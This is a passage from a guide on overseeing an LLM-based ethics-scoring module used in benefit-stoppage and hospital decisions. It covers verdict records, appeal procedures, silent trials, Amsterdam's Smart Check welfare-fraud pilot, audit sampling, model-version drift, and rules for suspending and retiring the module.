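A hospital module that decides who is eligible for care or sorts emergency patients by priority could also fall under Annex III. In other cases, patients have to rely on medical and data-protection law. A hospital should voluntarily give them the missing protections, because it would be hard to defend explaining why a payment was stopped but not why a treatment was.

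### The record for each verdict

Nobody can explain or challenge a verdict without a record of how the module produced it. The deployer should save the following for every case, including the ones the module approves. The entries show what the record of the mistaken stoppage would have contained.

| Part of the record | Entry for the wrong stoppage |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Stop disability benefit on 1 June after two missed assessments |
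| Inputs | The exact text the module received, and a list of documents in the file that it did not receive: one hospital letter |
| Module version | The release number, the prompt and the version of the language model |
| Standard | Rubric 3, approved on 12 January, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Score and verdict | 0.80, approve |
| Reasons | The answer to each criterion, with the line in the file that supports it |
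| Reviewer's decision | Her first judgment, final decision and reason, the time she spent and the size of the batch: 60 |
| Outcome | Payments stopped on 1 June; agency reversed the decision on 13 July |

The inputs are the most important part of the log. If the log only pointed to the woman's file, the module would appear to have seen the letter, because the letter is in the file today. A copy of what the module received quickly reveals the integrator's mistake, and the agency can then search for every other case with an unsent attachment. Saving the output is also essential, because a developer may withdraw a language model before anyone runs the case again.

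The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. In the UK, a claimant normally has one month to ask for a benefits decision to be reconsidered, but can apply up to 13 months after the decision if there is a good reason for the delay. An agency that deleted its records after six months could lose the evidence before the claimant applied. It should keep each record until the last date for a challenge has passed, and longer if a case is still open.

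These records contain sensitive information about claimants and staff, so only people who handle the case, its appeal or an audit should have access. Managers will also be tempted to use the time spent on each file to rush caseworkers, which would defeat the purpose of recording it.

### Notice, explanation, reconsideration and remedy

The law sets few useful time limits for this procedure. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data and can extend that by two months. Article 86 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline. A month is a long wait for someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent, and far too long for a patient on a ventilator. The limits below are therefore suggestions, which the deployer should adjust to local law.

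| Step | Benefits agency | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 14 days before a payment stops | Before the decision takes effect, in person or by phone |
| Explanation | Main reasons with the notice; full record within 5 working days of a request | In the same conversation, with a written note that day |
| Human reconsideration | Within 10 working days, while payments continue | Within 4 hours, or sooner if the patient's condition requires it |
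| Remedy | Payments restored within 2 working days; arrears and costs paid within 10 | Treatment plan changed at once |
| Outside review | Tribunal or ombudsman | Clinical ethics committee, then a court if necessary |

The notice letter should state the proposed decision, its date, the module's part in it and how to object. It should go out before the payment stops, because an error is much easier to correct while the woman still has her income. The agency also has to contact her in more than one way. She missed her assessments because she was in hospital, and she could easily miss a single letter to her home for the same reason.

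The notice should list the facts that decided the case and the documents the module received, so that the woman, or an adviser from a claimants' group, would see at once that the hospital letter was missing. It should also explain the agency's own reasons, because she is objecting to the loss of her benefit, and even a perfect account of how the module reached 0.80 would not by itself justify that loss.

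A caseworker who had no part in the first decision should reconsider it by reading the whole file, hearing from the claimant, and recording a judgment before seeing the score. She needs the authority to reverse the decision without asking the manager who set the target for stoppages. Running the module again does not count as reconsideration, because it would score the same incomplete file and return the same 0.80.

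The agency should keep paying a claimant while it reviews her objection, because a claimant wrongly left without income could lose her home. This will encourage some people to object without good reason, but a limit of ten working days keeps the agency's risk to about two weeks' money for each weak objection. If the agency misses the deadline, payments should continue until it decides.

In the hospital, a second consultant reconsiders the decision. She has to come quickly, because if the man's directive clearly applies, each extra day of ventilation wrongs him. His daughter should be able to question the decision without first understanding the score or proving that the module made a mistake.

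**Remedy.** Six weeks' arrears would not make up for all the woman's losses, so the agency should also cover costs caused directly by its error, such as bank charges and late fees on her rent. If she wants, it should tell her landlord in writing what happened. It should also apologize to her and explain what caused the error.

The agency then has to look for other people with the same problem. Many claimants never appeal, sometimes because they are ill or assume the computer must be right. If the record shows that the module missed attachments in 400 other stoppages, the agency should reopen all 400 and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints. It should also send successful appeals, with personal details removed, to the supplier and the integrator so that each can correct its part of the fault.

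## Piloting, auditing and suspending the module

An appeal reveals an error only after the error has hurt someone, and only if that person is well enough to complain. The deployer therefore has to look for errors itself, first while nobody acts on the module's output, then on a limited number of real decisions, and then for as long as the module stays in use. Almost all the evidence on how to do this comes from other scoring systems, including clinical prediction models, a Dutch welfare-fraud model and language models that mark essays.

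### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the module scores live cases, but the people making the decisions never see the scores. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, the evidence comes from comparing the logged output with what later happened or with another suitable reference. Such a trial can expose faults that sealed test files cannot. For example, the connection that dropped a claimant's hospital letter would show up within days.

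Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tried this with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model ran for six months on 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored its output where clinicians could not see it, so the predictions could not influence when a child went home. The researchers compared them with the actual stays month by month.

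An ethics-scoring module's scores can't be checked against a recorded fact such as a discharge date, so a panel has to label a sample of the trial's cases without seeing the scores. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring something closely related to the outcome that matters. A benefits agency could count how many decisions to stop payments its staff later reverse, but the count would leave out everyone who never appealed.

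The supplier should not change the module during the trial, because otherwise the results will describe several different modules. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model and recording missing data, delays, results for each group of patients, and how often patients are of a kind the model cannot handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with unusual inputs and notes that an American ethics board must first consider whether the system is a medical device. Hospitals will have to write much of the protocol themselves, since a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

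Hiding the module's output during the trial creates an ethical problem. If the module correctly gives a proposed stoppage a score of 0.1 and nobody looks, a claimant loses her income even though the agency had a warning about her case. Someone who takes no part in the ordinary decisions should read the lowest scores every day and have the power to halt a stoppage. The agency should count the halted stoppages separately, because halting them changes the outcomes of the cases it is studying.

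### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A system can do well in a silent trial and still fail when it goes live, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. Smart Check predicted which welfare applications contained errors worth investigating. It was a fraud-risk score rather than an ethics-scoring module, so it did not judge whether an investigation was acceptable. The case is still relevant because the city followed most of the advice a careful deployer would receive and let outsiders examine the results.

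Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs.

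The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city dropped some of the inputs in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

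According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the system made no final decisions. One enforcement officer checked each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and an employee from another department decided. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to stop them trusting the model too much.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of the results. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this stage worked much like a silent trial. The model was almost twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality wrongly as people with a Western one. The size and even the direction of a gap depended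 on how the city measured it:

| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data warranted an investigation. When groups differ in this way, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

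To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. When the city tested the new version, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had unintentionally grown.

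The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications for three months in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry says April to July.) The bias reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

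Lighthouse Reports cannot say for certain why performance fell. One likely cause is the threshold of 0.56. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but staff had been flagging only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications. A higher one would have flagged fewer people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If 10% of men and 12.2% of women are wrongly flagged, a pilot needs about 3,200 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably. The article does not give the number of applicants behind the 22% figure, though Lighthouse Reports has published the underlying tables.

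The pilot also had no comparison group. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening completely, so the city could no longer tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. Earlier tests had shown that caseworkers were biased too, mostly against women and Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping after years of work. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had said the city would see whether the system worked instead of insisting that it must, and the city kept to this.

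### A limited pilot with stopping rules

A benefits agency can create a comparison by randomly assigning half of the proposed benefit stoppages to the module and leaving the other half to its existing procedure. A panel then labels a sample from each half without knowing which half each case came from. The agency should also begin with one type of case, such as missed assessments, so that a fault affects fewer people.

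The agency should measure fairness by comparing how often the module misses wrong stoppages in each group, because the greater harm comes from the wrong stoppages it lets through. Amsterdam used a different measure for Smart Check, where a flag led to an investigation of the applicant and the harm came from wrong flags. If the module misses 10% of wrong stoppages for one group and 20% for another, detecting that difference reliably takes about 200 wrong stoppages from each group, which a short pilot will not supply. The agency can add earlier cases that a panel has already labelled, or accept that the pilot can reveal only very large differences.

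The agency should write its stopping rules before the pilot starts, for the same reason it set its test limits in advance. The rules below are invented examples based on the caseload worked out earlier, in which the module handles 5,000 proposals a month and refers about 11.6% of them.

| What the agency sees | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment stopped that every panel member would have kept | Halt approvals for that type of case the same day |
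| The module refers under 8% or over 15% of proposals in a week | Pause until someone finds the cause |
| More missed problems in the module's half than in the comparison half, by more than chance would explain | End the pilot |
| One group's wrong stoppages get through much more often than another's | End the pilot, or exclude that group's cases from automatic approval |
| Referred cases wait more than two working days | Send the module fewer cases |
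| The model, the prompt or the connection changes | Pause and repeat the tests |

Someone outside the project team should apply these rules, because the manager who argued for the module will find it easy to explain away one bad week after another.

A hospital pilot will be much smaller. An intensive-care unit might have 40 suitable ventilator decisions in six months, too few to compare rates. The unit would learn more by having two consultants discuss every case afterwards, including whether the score changed anyone's mind and whether that change was an improvement.

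### Three levels of audit

Once the module is in regular use, audits repeat this scrutiny at intervals. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for checking whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with principles set in advance. An auditor of an ethics-scoring module has to work at three levels.

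| Level | Question | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's governance | Do the people responsible do what they agreed to do? | Signed approvals, staffing, change records, interviews | A module that misjudges cases despite perfect paperwork |
| The module's behaviour | Does it still give the verdicts the standard requires? | Sealed cases, paired files, fixed test cases | Reviewers who ignore it, or documents that never reach it |
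| Outcomes for people | Who lost money or received unwanted treatment, and should they have? | Samples of finished cases, appeals, conversations with claimants and families | The cause of the harm |

An auditor should use what she finds at one level to decide what to check at the others. If interviews with claimants show that people often lose benefits after a hospital stay, she can test the module on files about hospital stays. If the module handles those files correctly, she should check the connection next, and then ask who approved it.

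Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a procedure for an organisation's own auditors in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They designed it for use before launch, but a deployer can repeat it every year. It has five stages, applied here to the benefits module:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors state what the module is for, which principles apply and how it could harm someone.
2. **Mapping.** They identify everyone who builds, runs or depends on the module, and interview staff about how they really use it.
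3. **Collecting artefacts.** They gather the approved standard, test results, prompts and change records. A missing document is a finding in itself.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the module fail, and rank each failure by how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on repairs and recommend whether to go ahead.

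The ranking in the fourth stage comes from engineering, where it helps designers of aircraft and medical devices find dangerous faults. The procedure depends on managers acting on the results. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, although these auditors can see code and records that an outsider may never obtain.

For 12 months, Mökander observed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit by an outside auditor. In a 2022 article, he and Luciano Floridi reported that the main difficulties were familiar ones for any large organisation: applying the same standards across departments that ran themselves, deciding which systems the audit covered, persuading staff to change how they worked, and measuring whether anything had improved.

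That last difficulty matters most for claimants and patients. An audit can confirm that a company has followed its principles without showing that anyone is better off, and a company with undemanding principles will pass more easily. Mökander concludes that ethics-based auditing helps organisations find and reduce some ethical risks but has serious conceptual, technical and institutional limits. He also warns that the word "audited" can create a false sense of security while auditors have no agreed best practice. One company that chose to be audited cannot show how a reluctant agency would behave.

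### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the cases the module approved last month, reads each one closely and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 sound cases in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a quick way to estimate this limit.

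A limit of 1% sounds reassuring, but in the caseload from earlier the module let through 8,840 proposals a month, and 1% of those is 88 people. The actual number of missed problems in that example was 20. Each has about a 3.4% chance of being in a sample of 300 (300 / 8,840), so the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

(1 − 300 / 8,840)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Half of such audits would find no errors in a month when the module failed 20 people. The auditor would need to read about 1,230 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that would take 205 hours, more than the caseworkers spend on all the referred cases.

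Targeted sampling gets much more from the same 300 files by looking first where problems are likely. Good places to look include:

- files with a document that the module did not receive
- scores just above the threshold for approval
- cases where a second scorer, built differently, disagrees with the first
- claimants with a recent hospital stay, a change of address or an interpreter
- approvals that staff signed in large batches

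Suppose 600 of the 8,840 files have an attachment that never reached the module, and 12 of the 20 missed problems are in those 600 files. If the auditor reads 200 of the 600 and 100 of the other files, she can expect to find four problems in the 200. The chance of finding none in the 200 is under 1%.

The auditor then has to scale up the results for each group separately. She can't report that the module fails in 4 of 300 cases, because she deliberately looked where she expected problems. Four problems in 200 files suggest about 12 in the full 600. Finding no problems in the other 100 files shows only that the rate there is probably below 3%, so nearly 250 people could still be affected. Targeted samples find faults that someone has anticipated, while random samples measure the overall rate and can also reveal unexpected faults. An agency could use targeted samples every month and pay for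 a large random one every year.

Both methods assume that the auditor recognises every problem she sees. If she overlooks three in ten, as the reviewers did in the earlier example, a clean sample is even less reassuring. Having two people read part of the sample independently would give some idea of how many problems they miss.

### When the model changes

An audit describes the module only as it was that day, and scorers built on commercial language models can change afterwards. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows by how much in essay marking. Sunkavalli had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, along with 1,400 essays in English. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who fixed his hypotheses before collecting the data.

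The models differed greatly in how harshly they marked. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. On the English essays, the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

The usual measure of quality, correlation with human marks, would not have revealed this. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model, but it only shows whether two markers put essays in a similar order. A marker who takes 150 points off every essay still puts them in the same order. That matters little to someone who only wants to rank essays, but an ethics-scoring module compares its score with a fixed threshold, so the lower score could change the result.

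Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of the same companies' models. All five comparisons showed a change in severity:

| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A rise like Nova's would move a proposed stoppage from 0.60 to 0.725 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is above the agency's upper threshold of 0.7, so the payment would now stop without a phone call, although nothing in the file had changed. A fall like the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make the module send many more sound cases to caseworkers who already have little time.

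These were all separately named versions, so the study does not show a model changing secretly under the same name. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected that a new version might change severity and leave agreement the same. Partway through the study, the provider unexpectedly classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like his. He found out because he sent a fixed set of essays to every model at intervals, and the requests to this one returned errors. Some of the model names he used were also labels that a provider can reassign to different software, so the same name may not always refer to the same model.

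The study tested essay marking rather than ethics scoring, and it used a single hosting platform. It also kept the models' answers too short for them to give reasons first, and doing so might have changed their marks. The size of the shifts may therefore not carry over to benefits or medicine, but the precautions are cheap enough to take anyway, since all 110,571 calls to the models cost about $460.

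**Version pinning.** The contract should name the exact dated version of the language model, forbid automatic upgrades and require several months' notice before withdrawal. If the provider withdraws the model early, the module should stop rather than switch to whatever model is available.

The deployer should keep a fixed set of test cases, score it every week and compare each case's score with its stored score. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest took about 100. The deployer should therefore use at least 100 cases, with plenty near its thresholds, and keep them from the supplier so that nobody can tune the module to them.

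**Re-approval.** The agency should test a new version as it would a new module, using the sealed tests and a short silent trial alongside the old version. The people who approved the first version should then decide whether to approve the new one. The agency also has to measure again how often cases in each score range contain a real problem, because its thresholds depend on that. Adjusting the scores to match a set of human judgments only partly helps. At one pass mark, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After an adjustment based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%.

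The fixed cases can't reveal a change in incoming cases. A new law, a redesigned letter or a rise in unemployment may produce files unlike any used to test the module. Comparing the fixed cases with live ones helps to separate the two kinds of drift.

| Scores on the fixed cases | Share of live cases referred | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of drift, though rare errors could still be rising |
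| Same | Changed | The cases, the forms or the connection have changed |
| Changed | Changed | The module has changed |
| Changed | Same | The module has changed, and its effects on live cases cancel out or affect only a few |

### Documentation cards and summary scores

An auditor who arrives two years after launch needs to know what the builders intended. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for recording this, designed for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The form has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the early trials, the finished system and the evidence that it works.

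Several of the questions are usefully awkward for a supplier. They cover what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether anyone should be measuring the property at all. They also cover which other models and prompts the builders tried, which would reveal a supplier who tested thirty prompts and reported the best. The supplier would also have to give the model's version and date of access, results that have not been averaged together, and plans to maintain or retire the system.

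For the benefits module, the builder might answer that the criteria miss "bereavement, domestic violence and anything recorded only in an attachment". A caseworker could use that answer every day. But the cards were written for people running evaluations, and none of the 45 questions covers how someone affected by a score can appeal against it. A deployer should add that question, along with the names of those who approved the standard. Because the builder fills in the cards, an auditor should check a few answers against the records.

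Managers will want something shorter than 45 answers. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose a family of measures that rate a system by the decisions it makes. Each decision *i* receives a value *aᵢ* for how well it meets a chosen ethical standard, and there are four ways to report the values for *N* decisions:

| Score | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | *aᵢ* | Judging one decision |
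| Total | sum of all *aᵢ* | Showing the overall amount of good or harm |
| Ratio | sum of all *aᵢ* / *N*, where each *aᵢ* is 0 or 1 | Showing what share of decisions was acceptable |
| Average | sum of all *aᵢ* / *N*, where each *aᵢ* can be anything from 0 to 1 | Showing how acceptable decisions were on average |

The method can compare a module, a group of caseworkers and the two working together, as long as someone values all their decisions by the same standard. It would therefore suit the parts of a pilot that make these comparisons. Waters and colleagues caution that such numbers are usually rough substitutes for the values people care about, and that people may reasonably disagree about what those values mean.

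An average can hide which people are most affected by errors. If 98% of an agency's 10,000 decisions are acceptable, the figure might be 99% for the 9,500 people with no recent hospital stay and only 79% for the 500 who had one. An average can also hide how bad the worst decisions are. Ten decisions worth 0.8 each have the same average as eight perfect decisions and two worth nothing. Averages also leave out the number of decisions. An agency that doubles its caseload and keeps its average at 98% wrongs twice as many people, which the total score would show.

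The result also depends on what counts as a decision. If the agency sends a claimant three correct letters and then wrongly stops her payment, it could report four decisions, 75% of them acceptable, or one wrong decision. Waters and colleagues say comparisons mean little unless both sides count decisions the same way. For benefits, the sensible unit is the decision the claimant could appeal against.

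A report on the module must never use the module's own scores. If a new version scored more leniently, the agency's average could rise in the same month that more people wrongly lost their benefits. Instead, a panel should rate a sample of the decisions, and the report should give the total and the results for each group alongside the average.

### Who should do the auditing

The three usual kinds of auditor have opposite strengths.

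| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own audit staff | Can see everything, at any time | Their managers may have chosen the module |
| A firm the deployer or supplier pays | Whatever the contract allows | Wants to be hired again |
| Journalists, academics or claimants' groups | Often little | Usually free to publish what they find |

The studies in this section show a tension between an auditor's access and financial independence. Mökander could watch AstraZeneca for a year under an agreement between the company and his university, and AstraZeneca also paid for his doctorate as part of that agreement. He discloses this and reports limits that a company might prefer to leave out, but readers have to take the arrangement into account. Lighthouse Reports had no such arrangement in Amsterdam, but data-protection law prevented the city from handing over individual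 records. The journalists designed the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. They still think this kind of remote access could become a model for auditing public algorithms.

An agency could improve on it by letting the outside auditor use a secure computer on its premises, read individual files under a duty of confidentiality, and choose the sample herself. Staff who choose the sample will be tempted to leave out the untidy files, which often contain the missed problems. The supplier should have to give her the prompts, weights and test results even if it considers them trade secrets.

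The supplier should not choose the auditor or pay her directly. A hospital's board could appoint her, as could a national audit office or an ombudsman in the case of a public agency. Her fee should be fixed before she starts and should not depend on the result, and she should have no other business with the supplier. The agency should publish her report, with only personal details removed, so that it cannot quietly replace an auditor who finds too many problems.

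Baird and colleagues, writing about clinical alerts, suggest that a different group should check each interested group for possible bias, and that a patient representative should take part in the final check. Their test for every design choice is whether it benefits patients at least as much as anyone else. An auditor can apply the same test to a threshold, which probably fails if the agency raised its referrals only when its budget allowed.

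Audit laws may not cover this kind of module. Some regulate auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a register could help an agency find an auditor but would not oblige it to hire one. Other laws require certain companies to be audited. For Illinois SB 315 or any similar statute, an agency should check which organisations it obliges, which systems it covers and which risks the auditor must examine. A law limited to developers of the most powerful general models would apply to the company whose language model is inside the module, but not to the agency or to a supplier that only wrote the rubric. Nor would it cover METHAD's graph of 54 links. Even a thorough audit of the language model would not reveal that hospital letters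 were going missing in one benefits office.

A deployer should therefore write the audit into its own contracts and rules, whatever the law requires.

### Suspension, correction and retirement

A named person should be able to suspend the module at once, without first proving what went wrong, and any reviewer should be able to ask for it. The grounds for suspension should include:

- scores on the fixed test cases that move beyond an agreed limit
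- a serious wrong decision that the module approved and that could happen again
- a provider that changes or withdraws the language model
- missing or incomplete records of verdicts
- a change in the law or in the approved standard
- reviewers who have too many cases to examine them properly

Switching off the module is not always safe. If a hospital suspends an adviser, the consultant goes on making the decision as before. If the agency suspends an alarm, the case-management system will go on proposing 10,000 decisions a month with nothing checking them. The agency must therefore suspend automatic stoppages at the same time and keep paying people until a caseworker has looked at their files. Checking every proposal by hand would take roughly ten full-time staff. An agency without them will have to postpone many stoppages, and it should work out the cost of this before launch. Otherwise,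 managers will be reluctant to suspend a faulty module.

The agency then has to find the people affected, using the saved record of each verdict. To do this, it also needs to know when the fault began. Suppose the module passed its weekly test on 2 March and failed on 9 March because its scores had risen by 0.125. All of the verdicts between those dates, about 2,300, are suspect. With monthly tests, there could have been 10,000. A caseworker should first read the approvals that scored between 0.70 and 0.825, because the old version would probably have sent those to a caseworker. She should then read a sample of the rest, in case the fault was more complicated than a uniform rise.

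Rescoring old cases with a repaired module is a quick way to sort them, but a person should make each new decision, particularly if the repair has not yet passed its tests. If the supplier uses past verdicts as examples or training data, it also has to remove the wrong ones, or the next version may learn to repeat them.

Before it returns to use, a repaired module should go through sealed tests, a silent trial and a limited pilot, as a new one does. The agency can shorten these stages if the fault was simple, such as a wrong setting in the connection. If the same kind of fault recurs after a repair, the agency should consider giving up the module.

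Retirement can also make sense when nothing has gone wrong. The agency may find that a plain database check for hospital stays catches most of the same problems, or that the host system has improved and now makes few wrong proposals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that studies of clinical AI often call for plans to take models out of use, but that there is little direct evidence of how organisations do it. The agency will have to decide for itself who takes over the work, how long to keep the records for possible appeals, and how to tell claimants and staff.

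It should also publish what it learned. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last edited in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. The entry gives no results from the pilot and no reason for stopping, and it still describes the model as better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. An official in another city who read only that entry might decide to build the same system.
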